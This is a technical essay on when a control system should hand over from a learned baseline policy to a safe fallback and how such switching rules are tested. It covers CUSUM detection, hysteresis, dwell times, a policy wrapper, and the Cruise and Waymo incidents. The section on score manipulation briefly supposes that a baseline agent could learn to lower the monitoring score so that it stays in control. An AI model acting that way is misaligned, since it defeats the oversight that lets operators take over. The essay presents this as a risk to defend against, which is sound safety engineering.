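In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case expected detection delay among all rules with at least a given average time to a false alarm. The worst case is taken over both the time of the change and the observations before it. A threshold of log(1,000), or 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps before a false alarm. After the fault, W grows by an average of 0.084 per step, so detection takes roughly 80 steps, which may be too slow if each near-miss could have been a crash.

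Another approach treats the evidence as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the baseline still works. The monitor starts with 1 unit of capital, multiplies it by f₁(x)/f₀(x) at each step, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the baseline still works, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the run. But the capital has no equivalent of CUSUM's reset to zero, so 100 quiet steps reduce it to 0.0002, and an alarm then requires eight near-misses in a row. *Learn then Bet* (2026) applies betting to language-model agents. It trains the monitor on complete runs, although in operation the monitor sees only the steps so far, and it uses an error budget to balance false interventions against missed ones.

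CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule both require the designer to specify what the fault will look like. If the fault raises the near-miss rate to 5% instead of the 10% the designer assumed, the CUSUM total above no longer grows on average, so detection can take far longer even though near-misses have more than doubled. Near-misses can also cluster when nothing is wrong. A car that has more of them in heavy traffic could hand over to the fallback every rush hour. To prevent this, the designer can make f₀ and f₁ depend on the traffic, so that the detector compares the car with a working car in the same conditions.

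## Switching back and the cost of switching

A rule like Shiryaev's switches to the fallback once and never switches back. Most agents should return to the baseline when the danger has passed, since the fallback is slower or less effective. The simplest rule uses a single threshold, with the fallback acting while the score is above it and the baseline acting while the score is below. An agent with this rule can switch back and forth repeatedly whenever the score stays near the threshold. Noise in the score alone can cause this, and the fallback can also cause it by reducing the risk. When a car brakes, its risk drops below the threshold, so the baseline returns and accelerates, and the risk rises again.

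Each switch usually adds some overhead. A robot may have to slow down before another controller can take over, and a language model that takes over a conversation has to read it first.

### Two thresholds

Let V_B be the expected total reward if the baseline takes the next step, and let V_F be the expected total reward if the fallback takes it. In both cases, the agent makes the best choice at every later step, and we subtract penalties for violations and the cost of any later switches. Switching to the fallback costs k₁, and switching back costs k₂.

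For an agent using the baseline, staying is worth V_B and switching is worth V_F − k₁, so it should switch when V_F − V_B > k₁. By the same argument, an agent using the fallback should return to the baseline when V_B − V_F > k₂. While V_F − V_B is between −k₂ and k₁, the agent keeps its current policy. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and most thermostats use it.

Suppose k₁ = 2, k₂ = 1, and the agent starts with the baseline. The table shows which policy acts at each step, with the cost of each switch in brackets.

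| Step | V_F − V_B | Two thresholds | One threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Baseline | Fallback (2) |
| 2 | −0.3 | Baseline | Baseline (1) |
| 3 | 2.3 | Fallback (2) | Fallback (2) |
| 4 | 0.2 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 5 | −0.4 | Fallback | Baseline (1) |
| 6 | 0.6 | Fallback | Fallback (2) |
| 7 | −1.2 | Baseline (1) | Baseline (1) |
| Total cost | | 3 | 9 |

With two thresholds, the agent switches twice instead of six times. It uses the worse policy at steps 1 and 5, but the difference there is only 0.4, which is less than the cost of either switch.

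The same band can be expressed in terms of risk. If a violation carries a penalty of 100 and the fallback earns 3 units less reward than the baseline, the agent should leave the baseline when the fallback would prevent more than 0.05 expected violations, and return when it would prevent fewer than 0.02. If switching were free, both thresholds would be 0.03.

V_B and V_F should include the costs of future switches. Calculating them as if switching were free, and using the costs only as thresholds, can give the wrong answer. Suppose two steps remain, and the fallback earns 2.5 more than the baseline in the first and 4 less in the second. With free switching, V_F − V_B is 2.5, which is above k₁ = 2, so the agent would switch. But it would then incur a cost of 1 to return to the baseline for the last step. Including that cost lowers V_F − V_B to 1.5, which is below k₁, so the agent should stay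 with the baseline.

*A Finite Horizon Optimal Multiple Switching Problem* (2007) expresses this dependence as a system of inequalities. The value of being in one policy is at least the value of being in any other minus the cost of switching to it, so the designer has to solve for all the values together. In continuous time, according to *Systems of quasi-variational inequalities related to the switching problem* (2016), it is optimal to switch as soon as the current policy's value equals the best alternative's value minus the switching cost. The gap between the two values never exceeds the cost in that setting because each value already includes the option to switch at once.

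### Two stable controllers can make an unstable system

Frequent switching can also be dangerous in itself. Suppose a machine has two errors, p and q, and each controller changes them as follows at every step:

- Baseline: new p = 2q, new q = 0.
- Fallback: new p = 0, new q = 2p.

Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if the controllers alternate, starting with the baseline, initial errors of (p, q) = (0, 1) become (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0). After ten steps, the remaining error is 1,024.

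*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) distinguishes stability under *every* switching sequence from stability under some useful class of sequences. The machine is not stable under every sequence, but it is stable under those in which each controller acts for at least two steps in a row. Such a minimum is called a *dwell time*.

To see how long a dwell time must be in general, give each controller an "energy", a number that measures how far the system is from its target and falls at a rate of at least r while that controller acts. The two controllers measure energy differently, so a switch can multiply it by up to some factor μ. A switch followed by a time τ under the new controller therefore multiplies the energy by at most μe^(−rτ). This is less than 1 if

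τ > ln μ / r

For μ = 4 and r = 1 per second, the dwell time must be more than 1.39 seconds.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that switching only has to be slow on average to guarantee stability. They allow at most N₀ + t/τ switches in any period of length t, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for occasional bursts. *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) gives the same limit, ln μ / r, for the average dwell time. However, a minimum dwell time found by another method to guarantee stability may not do so as an average, as Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) show with an example in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

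Stability also doesn't rule out violations. With μ = 4, three quick switches can multiply the energy by 64 before it declines, and the system may hit something in the meantime.

These results assume that both controllers are stable, but there may be no proof that a learned baseline is. If the baseline is unstable, the fallback has to run long enough to offset the instability, as *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems having stable and unstable subsystems* (2009) explains. For example, if the energy grows at a rate of 0.1 under the baseline and shrinks at a rate of 0.3 under the fallback, the fallback has to run for more than a quarter of the time, plus enough to cancel the jumps in energy at the switches.

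### Leaving at once and returning slowly

A dwell time can prevent a switch that the system urgently needs. If the baseline has to act for at least 2 seconds, a car at 20 m/s may travel another 40 metres towards an obstacle before it can brake. Hespanha and Morse point out that in nonlinear systems the state can become infinite before the dwell time ends. For example, a quantity x that grows at the rate x² goes from 1 to infinity in one second.

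One hysteresis rule never forbids a switch. It scores each candidate controller on the recent prediction errors of the model behind it, and switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. With m controllers, and old errors fading at a rate f, the average dwell time is ln(1 + h)/(fm), which is about 2 seconds for two controllers, h = 0.5 and f = 0.1 per second. So hysteresis can guarantee slow switching on average, as well as reduce switching costs.

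When one of the policies is a safe fallback, a simpler solution is to impose the dwell time only on the fallback. The agent can then leave the baseline at any moment, but has to wait before returning to it. This makes sense because waiting under the baseline can cause a violation, while waiting under a safe fallback loses only reward.

The rule also keeps switching slow on average. If the fallback always acts for at least a time τ, handovers are at least τ apart, and so are returns. A period of length t therefore contains at most 2 + 2t/τ switches, which gives an average dwell time of τ/2. In the example that needed 1.39 seconds, running the fallback for 2.8 seconds each time is enough, even if the baseline sometimes acts for only one step.

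The system should return to the baseline only when the dwell time has ended, the score is below the lower threshold, and the baseline's next step would keep the system in the recoverable set. If the fallback is safer only on average, the designer may need to allow an earlier return in cases like a car that has started to brake beside the lorry it was overtaking.

### The universal policy wrapper

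*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule that lets the baseline return to control only a limited number of times. A revised version with the same title (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, November 2026) changed part of the theory and added much larger tests. The task is to reach a target region and stay there. The fallback is known to do this, though not efficiently. The baseline is a learned policy that usually earns more reward than the fallback, with a critic that estimates its future reward from each state.

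The wrapper keeps a record, which starts as the critic's value for the first state. At each step t, it does the following:

1. If the critic's value for the current state beats the record by at least ν, the baseline acts and this value becomes the new record.
2. Otherwise, the baseline acts with probability λᵗp, and the fallback acts the rest of the time. Here p is the initial trust in the baseline, and λ is a number below 1 that makes this trust shrink.

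In the revised version, the fallback also takes over by default whenever the system is in the target region. Suppose the record is −50, ν is 1 and p is 0. A state with value −49.5 goes to the fallback. A state with value −48.8 goes to the baseline and sets a new record, so a following state with value −48.5 goes to the fallback again. The wrapper never estimates the fallback's value, so it can't determine whether switching is an improvement. It treats a rising critic value as a sign of progress.

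The main theorem states that the wrapped system reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the fallback's assumed chance of failure. If the critic's values have an upper limit, the record can rise by ν only finitely many times. The expected number of random selections is at most p/(1 − λ), so these also end, and from some point on only the fallback acts.

Because the assumed bound on the fallback's success probability must hold from every state, the fallback must reach the target with probability 1 for any ε below 1. If it had a positive probability of never reaching the target, some runs would pass through states where success was very unlikely, which the assumption rules out.

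The theorem also gives no useful deadline. If the critic starts at −100 and can't exceed 0, a ν of 0.0155, the value used for one of the test tasks, permits about 6,450 new records, but a run of that task has only 200 steps. The random selections can last even longer. The probability that none occurs from step t onward is at least

exp(−λᵗp / [(1 − λ)(1 − λᵗp)])

This reaches 90% after 103 steps with λ = 0.95 and p = 1, but takes about 108,000 steps with λ = 0.9999 and p = 0.5, as in one of the 2025 tests.

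The 2025 version also limited how far the system could stray from the target, but its proof included the fallback's chance of exceeding that limit only once, even though the fallback starts over after every action by the baseline. The revised limit on the average distance grows with the expected number of restarts. The limit it implies for the largest distance during a run is very loose. For 200 steps, the distance that the system has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding is about 4,000 times the limit on the average.

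### What the wrapper achieved in tests

Bolychev and colleagues tested the wrapper on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with 30 trials per setting. With p = 0, every run reached the target, and the wrapper earned more than the fallback alone. With p at 0.5 or 0.95, some runs with partly trained baselines ended before they reached the target. Shrinking the probability hardly mattered, because with λ = 0.9999 it is still 98% of its initial value after 200 steps.

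The revised version sets λ according to the length of the run. It covers four tasks, six settings and baselines from three stages of training, with 100 trials each. The table shows results for well-trained baselines under a cautious setting called Guarded, in which the random selections alone give the baseline about 10% of the steps on average. The fallback and the wrapper reached the target in every run shown.

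| Task | Baseline's reward | Runs in which the baseline reached the target | Fallback's reward | Wrapper's reward | Steps under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −341 | 77% | −373 | −203 | 85% |
| Pole on a cart | −625 | 92% | −763 | −481 | 85% |
| Underwater vehicle | −539 | 100% | −660 | −498 | 83% |

The wrapper did better than either policy alone on all three tasks, although its advantage over the baseline on the cart task was not statistically significant. In the fourth task, a robot can collect treasure on its way to the target. Under the Guarded setting, the robot always reached the target and earned a reward of 33, compared with −30 for the fallback. A setting that used the baseline for about 70% of the steps earned 34, but only 6% of the runs ended at the target, a failure that a designer would miss by looking only at reward.

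The wrapper can also reach the target and still earn a low reward. With a poorly trained baseline, the underwater vehicle reached the target in every run under the Guarded setting but earned a reward of −1,889, far less than the fallback alone. Across all tasks and settings with poorly trained baselines, the wrapper earned significantly less than the fallback in 15 of 24 comparisons and significantly more in one.

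Malaniya and colleagues also added random noise to the critic. Even when the noise was 200 times as large as ν, every run reached the target, but the underwater vehicle's reward fell from −560 to −658, about the same as the fallback's. This is probably because one lucky reading sets a record that later readings can't beat, so the fallback acts almost all the time. Noise made the wrapper more cautious in these tests, but a critic that is consistently wrong about some states could have a different effect.

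The wrapper doesn't check for violations, and Malaniya and colleagues say their results don't establish that the robot satisfies constraints or avoids collisions. A run can count as a success even if the robot hits several people on its way to the target.

### Who should decide on the return

The wrapper allows automatic returns to the baseline for a while, then hands control to the fallback permanently. Other systems might need a person to approve each return. The best choice depends mainly on whether the cause of the handover is likely to persist and how much harm returning too early would do.

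Suppose an alarm has triggered a handover with 1,000 hours of operation left. There is a 90% chance that the alarm was false and a 10% chance that the baseline has a permanent fault. If the alarm was false, each hour under the fallback loses 1 unit. The system can return to the baseline automatically after 10 hours, but a faulty baseline then does some harm before the next alarm. Alternatively, it can wait for a human review, which takes 48 hours, adds 20 units of loss and always finds the fault. The table shows the expected loss for two levels of harm, ignoring further false alarms.

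| Rule for return | Harm of 30 per faulty return | Harm of 10,000 per faulty return |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 900 | 900 |
| Automatic, without limit | 309 | 100,009 |
| Automatic, at most three times | 18 | 3,009 |
| After human review | 63 | 63 |

If the harm is small, automatic return with a limit is best. Without a limit, a faulty baseline comes back about 100 times. If the harm is large, even three automatic returns are too many, and the review is easily worth its delay. Even if reviewers missed one fault in ten, the expected loss in the last column would rise from 63 to about 163, which is still much lower than the loss from never returning.

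Automatic return to the baseline is more attractive when the danger comes from the situation, such as an obstacle in the way, because the agent can observe when the danger has gone. A period without incidents under the fallback is much weaker evidence that a faulty baseline has recovered, since the baseline wasn't acting. Before approving a return, a reviewer can run the baseline on inputs recorded before the handover, or let it propose actions while the fallback stays in control.

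## Testing a switching rule and finding its failures

Someone has to decide whether a finished rule is good enough to use. That reviewer needs test cases that nobody used to build the score or set the threshold and, if possible, the outcome of both policies in each case. Suppose a test of 10,000 cases gives these results:

| Which policy would cause a violation | Cases | Rule hands over | Rule keeps baseline |
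|---|---|---|---|
| Only the baseline | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Only the fallback | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Neither | 9,450 | 630 | 8,820 |

The 100 cases at the top right are *missed switches*, in which a handover would have prevented a violation. Of the 1,000 handovers, 700 were *needless*, meaning they prevented no violation, and 10 of those caused one. A rule can be good even if many of its switches are needless. If the baseline has a 0.18 risk of a violation in some situation and the fallback has none, 82% of handovers there will look needless afterwards, even under the best possible rule.

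The reviewer should compare the rule with three simple alternatives. The table uses assumed costs of 1 per decision under the baseline and 5 under the fallback. Random mixing is set to have the same risk as the rule.

| Policy | Violation risk | Share handed over | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 5.0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Always fallback | 1.5% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Random mixing | 2.1% | 83% | 4.3 |
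| Switching rule | 2.1% | 10% | 1.4 |

Comparing a switching rule with random mixing shows how much the rule's score contributes. In a two-action version of the X-ray task, Joshi and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two. Their rule changed the action for 3% of patients and sent 43% for additional testing, while random mixing changed it for 4% and sent 44%. A designer might reasonably decide that such a score isn't worth maintaining.

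A switching rule can score well on one measure and still be a bad rule. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) describes tests of models that sort inputs into categories and have a fallback option for inputs that fit none. Renaming that option from "Other" to "None" cut needless use of it from 10.2% to 6.3%, but the share of inputs that the model got right in every version of the test fell from 43.8% to 22.7%.

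Indirect measures of safety can also mislead. In Tomashevskiy's simulated merging task, the switching rule lowered the average collision rate from 11.2% to 1.2%, but the minimum distance to other vehicles shrank from 25.4 to 19.8 under moderately changing traffic. A reviewer who looked only at distance would have rejected the rule.

### How many tests are enough

If the violation risk is p, the chance of no violations in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if n tests produce no violations, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 3/n. Showing that the risk is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no violations, about 4,750 with one violation, or about 6,300 with two.

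A rule that meets the limit can easily fail a test of this size. A rule with a true risk of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a violation. With a true risk of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A designer who expects to be only slightly under the limit should plan a much larger test that allows some violations, and fix its size in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

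The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand steps from 30 trips may amount to little more than 30 tests, since conditions hardly change within a trip. Running the same cases again with a differently trained copy of the model doesn't increase the number of independent cases, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out.

If the budget is larger, the reviewer will see some violations and has to allow for chance. A rule with a true risk of 5% will usually produce violations in 3% to 7% of cases in a test of 400.

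### What would have happened otherwise

A benchmark can provide the outcome of both policies, but once the fallback takes over in a system in use, nobody sees what the baseline would have done. For example, California's utilities regulator counts the stops of two minutes or more in which a driverless taxi can't proceed without outside help. Waymo (2026), which runs such taxis, pointed out in a filing that people can't always be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop.

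This gap can make a good rule look unnecessary. Suppose the baseline has a 30% risk of a violation in a tenth of cases and a 1% risk in the rest, and the rule hands exactly the high-risk cases to the fallback. The records then show a violation rate of 1% under the baseline, but without the rule it would be 3.9%.

Simulation lets testers run both policies from the same starting state. It is also the safest way to find handovers that come too late. However, it covers only events that its builders thought of, and it can model other drivers' reactions incorrectly.

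The reviewer can also run the baseline *in shadow*, so that it keeps proposing actions after a handover but nobody carries them out. This works well for a question-answering service, where someone can grade the unused answer. It works less well for driving, because once the fallback has braked for a second, the baseline is responding to a situation it would not have reached by itself.

Where a violation does little harm, the system can make *randomised exceptions*, keeping the baseline in a small random share of the cases that it would normally hand over. Suppose it does so in 2% of 10,000 such cases, and the baseline causes 30 violations in these 200. The baseline's estimated risk in handed-over cases is then about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. If the fallback's risk in the same cases is 3%, the experiment causes about 24 additional violations. That may be acceptable if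 the violations are wrong answers to quiz questions, but not if they are collisions.

Evaluators can also use the same records to test other thresholds, by reweighting them as Prinster and colleagues do. This works only if the system recorded how likely it was to take each action and had some chance of taking any action the new threshold calls for. A deterministic rule without exceptions provides no data about the action it didn't take.

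### Shared failures

People often argue for a fallback by multiplying its failure rate by the baseline's, which assumes that the two fail independently. If each fails 1% of the time and the system always notices when the baseline fails, then under that assumption both fail in only 0.01% of cases. But a fallback with the same 1% overall failure rate could fail in 30% of the cases where the baseline does. Both would then fail in 0.3% of cases, thirty times as many.

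Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or an architecture. A larger model from the same family, a common choice of fallback, may therefore offer less protection than its average score suggests.

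Changing the threshold can't fix errors that the baseline and the fallback share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines systems in which a cheap model grades work and passes its less confident verdicts to a second model. On most of the datasets with graded scores, the first model's confidence helped predict its errors. But on all of these datasets, the errors that both models made were most common among the first model's most confident verdicts, which the system keeps. Passing on more of these verdicts would correct few errors, because the second model usually makes the same mistake.

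We detect shared failures by running the fallback on cases where the baseline has failed. A general test contains too few of these cases. With a baseline failure rate of 1%, 3,000 cases include about 30 failures, and if the fallback fails on 9 of those, its true failure rate on such cases could be anywhere from 15% to 49%. So it makes sense to collect baseline failures deliberately.

A fallback with different training data, sensors or power supply from the baseline is less likely to share its failures, so it may be the better choice even if it is worse on average. For example, if the baseline fails 1% of the time, a fallback that fails in 30% of those cases gives a joint failure rate of 0.3%. Replacing it with one that fails more often overall, at 3%, but in only 5% of baseline failures reduces the joint rate to 0.05%.

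### A fallback that causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Pulling over was a fallback meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic, according to an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with its regulators. After a collision, the software selected between staying still and moving out of traffic, based on factors such as the location of the impact. In this case it misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, for which the prescribed response was to pull over. Cruise also reported that a mapping error contributed, because the software didn't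 detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. The analysis found that the car had not been in a degraded state just before the accident, so a rule that monitored for malfunctions would not have been triggered beforehand.

Road tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, it takes 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate is below one in 10 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove 100 miles a day, they would cover that distance in about ten months. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million miles would take them more than eight years.

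Tests of a fallback should therefore start in the situations where it takes over, including those the software has misclassified. Cruise spent about three weeks after the accident reviewing past driving data and simulating comparable situations. Its software update would have kept the car still. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which notes that the recall was intended to address the behaviour after a collision and that Cruise had since ceased operations.

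Such tests should also include the option of doing nothing further. Suppose standing still in traffic has an expected harm of 1 unit and dragging someone has a harm of 1,000. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%, so a detector that is 99% sure nobody is there isn't sure enough. This kind of failure appears in test records as a violation after a handover, in a case that the baseline or a simple stop would have handled safely.

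### Many handovers at once

Most tests run one agent at a time, so they can't show what happens when a fleet needs the same fallback at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which contributed to congestion.

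In its filing to the utilities regulator, Waymo says 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. There were no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though it notes that not all were related to dark signals. In over 96% of these stops, the car later continued by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. It also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

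Such a system can fail suddenly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars share remote workers who can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car normally asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving, the workers get 8 requests a minute and there is hardly any delay. If a power cut makes each car ask once every 20 minutes, 800 moving cars would send 40 requests a minute. The queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, because the workers can keep up with requests from that many. The other 400 stand still, each waiting an average of 20 minutes. If the cars asked only once every 50 minutes, the workers could keep up with all 800 and most of the queue would disappear.

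In such a system, each car may have a low risk on its own, so the reviewer has to test the whole fleet against a single cause that affects many cars at once. In operation, the warning sign is a rise in how long agents wait for the fallback. Waymo's remedies are an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way for staff to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

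Recovery can be difficult too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. Staff may need to free them in a particular order, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. A last resort that needs no shared resource, such as parking at the nearest safe place, would reduce the dependence on remote staff, if the car can get there without help.

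### Groups hidden by an average

Suppose 5% of cases belong to a group with a violation risk of 40%. This group adds 2 percentage points to the overall risk. If the risk in all other cases is 3%, the total is 4.85%, and the rule passes a test with a 5% risk budget.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that, in general, an overall risk budget of α allows a risk of up to α/p in a group that makes up a share p of the cases. They study language-model agents that fill in the fields of a command, such as the recipient and text of an email. About 12% of the fields determined where an action would go, so an overall budget of 1% could permit violations in about 8% of those fields. To limit the risk in this group to 1% with a single threshold for all fields, the designer would have to cut the overall budget to 0.12%.

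The proposed solution is a separate threshold for each kind of field. Each kind needs its own calibration data, with at least 99 cases for a 1% budget. Fields containing passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set. The method therefore combines such rare fields with other high-risk ones, so it no longer guarantees a limit for credentials alone.

The reviewer can look for hidden groups by reporting results separately for each location, type of user or level of traffic that might matter. A group that makes up 5% of 3,000 tests has only 150 cases. Even if none of those cases is a violation, the group's risk could be as high as 2%. To check a stricter limit, the reviewer has to add test cases from that group.

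### Changed conditions

The guarantees for a calibrated threshold assume exchangeability, so they no longer hold when new cases stop resembling the calibration data. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the expected risk under the new conditions is at most the risk budget plus a measure of how far the two distributions differ. For example, if 10% of cases now come from a completely new source, a rule's risk could rise from 5% to 14.5%, and the formula gives a limit of 15%. The limit is reliable but rarely low enough to be reassuring, and calculating it requires knowing how much the distribution has changed.

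If the designer knows which cases have become more common, reweighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee. Suppose night trips make up 10% of the calibration data but 40% of trips after deployment. Each night case should then get a weight of 4 and each day case a weight of 2/3. If the risk is 10% at night and 2% by day, the estimated overall risk rises from 2.8% to 5.2%. The uneven weights also make the estimate less precise, so 1,000 weighted cases give about the same precision as 500 unweighted ones. Aldirawi, Li and Guo note that large weights may require larger calibration samples.

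In practice, somebody has to estimate the weights. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats them as given, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) requires a shift that the designer can quantify. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves limits on the true risk when the weights are estimates. These limits depend on the error in the weights and on any change in the risk of otherwise identical cases. Reweighting can't correct the second. For example, if worn brakes make every night trip more dangerous, giving the old night trips more weight doesn't account for the added danger.

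A threshold can also be adjusted automatically, becoming stricter after each miss and slightly looser after each success. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a test of this method on limits for prediction errors, which were calibrated on short conversations and used on long ones. The fixed limit was too cautious, covering 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%. The adaptive limit brought coverage back to 90.0%. But the method relies on observed outcomes, and after a switch to the fallback, the baseline's outcome is missing. It also controls only a long-run average, so violations can accumulate before the threshold has adjusted enough.

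A switching rule can change the data it receives. If a service sends hard questions to a slow model, users may start to phrase them differently. Testing before release can't fully predict such changes. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses calibration for systems whose use alters the data.

The switch rate can give early warning of a problem because it can be measured before outcomes are known. If a rule normally hands over 10% of cases but hands over 14% of the next 1,000, and the cases are independent, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. A stable rate is weak evidence that the rule still works, because the risk can change without affecting the score.

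### A score that someone can influence

People may try to manipulate the score that triggers a switch. Someone who wants the baseline to act in a dangerous case can try to lower it. Others may try to raise it to force the system onto a slower or weaker fallback, or to overload the staff who provide the fallback. The baseline may also learn to lower the score if its training rewards it for staying in control.

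An average over ordinary test cases is a poor guide to performance when someone can choose which dangerous cases the system encounters. If the score misses 2% of dangerous cases in testing, nearly all the chosen cases may belong to that 2%. The table shows which parts of the earlier results still hold.

| Result | What it relies on | When someone chooses the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | New cases resemble the calibration data | Lapses |
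| Reweighting | Known differences in how common cases are | Lapses, because nobody knows the weights |
| The 3/n limit | New cases resemble the test cases | Lapses |
| CUSUM's limit on false alarms | A known distribution while the baseline works | Lapses |
| Recoverable-set check | A correct current state and one correct prediction | Holds if nobody can falsify the measurements |
| Exact-safe fallback | No assumption about which cases arrive | Holds after a handover, but can't help if the switch never happens |

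Rahman and colleagues claim a guarantee only if the data are exchangeable or the thresholds have been recalibrated. When conditions have changed and they are still using the old thresholds, they report only how often the method met its budget in tests.

An unusual number of cases just below the threshold is a sign of manipulation. So is a switch rate that differs sharply between sources of otherwise similar cases. The best remedy is to base the score on information that nobody with an interest in the result can alter. If that isn't possible, it can help to add a separate check with different inputs or to limit what the baseline may do regardless of the score. People who didn't build the rule should also try both to trigger and to prevent a switch, and the reviewer should judge the rule by the worst result they achieve.

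### Acceptance checklist

- Nobody used the test cases to train the score or set the threshold.
- The results include violation risk, switch rate, cost, and missed and needless switches, alongside always-baseline, always-fallback and random mixing.
- The number of independent tests supports the claimed limit, both overall and for each group that matters.
- The designer has measured how often the fallback fails in cases where the baseline fails.
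- Tests of the fallback start in the situations where it takes over, including misclassified ones, and show that it acts in time and doesn't alternate rapidly with the baseline.
- The fallback has enough capacity if one event affects every agent at once.
- Someone independent has tried both to prevent switches and to force them.
- The designer has written down the conditions under which the calibration holds, and a named person will recalibrate or suspend the rule when they change.
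- The system records enough, through shadow runs or harmless exceptions, to estimate what the other policy would have done.
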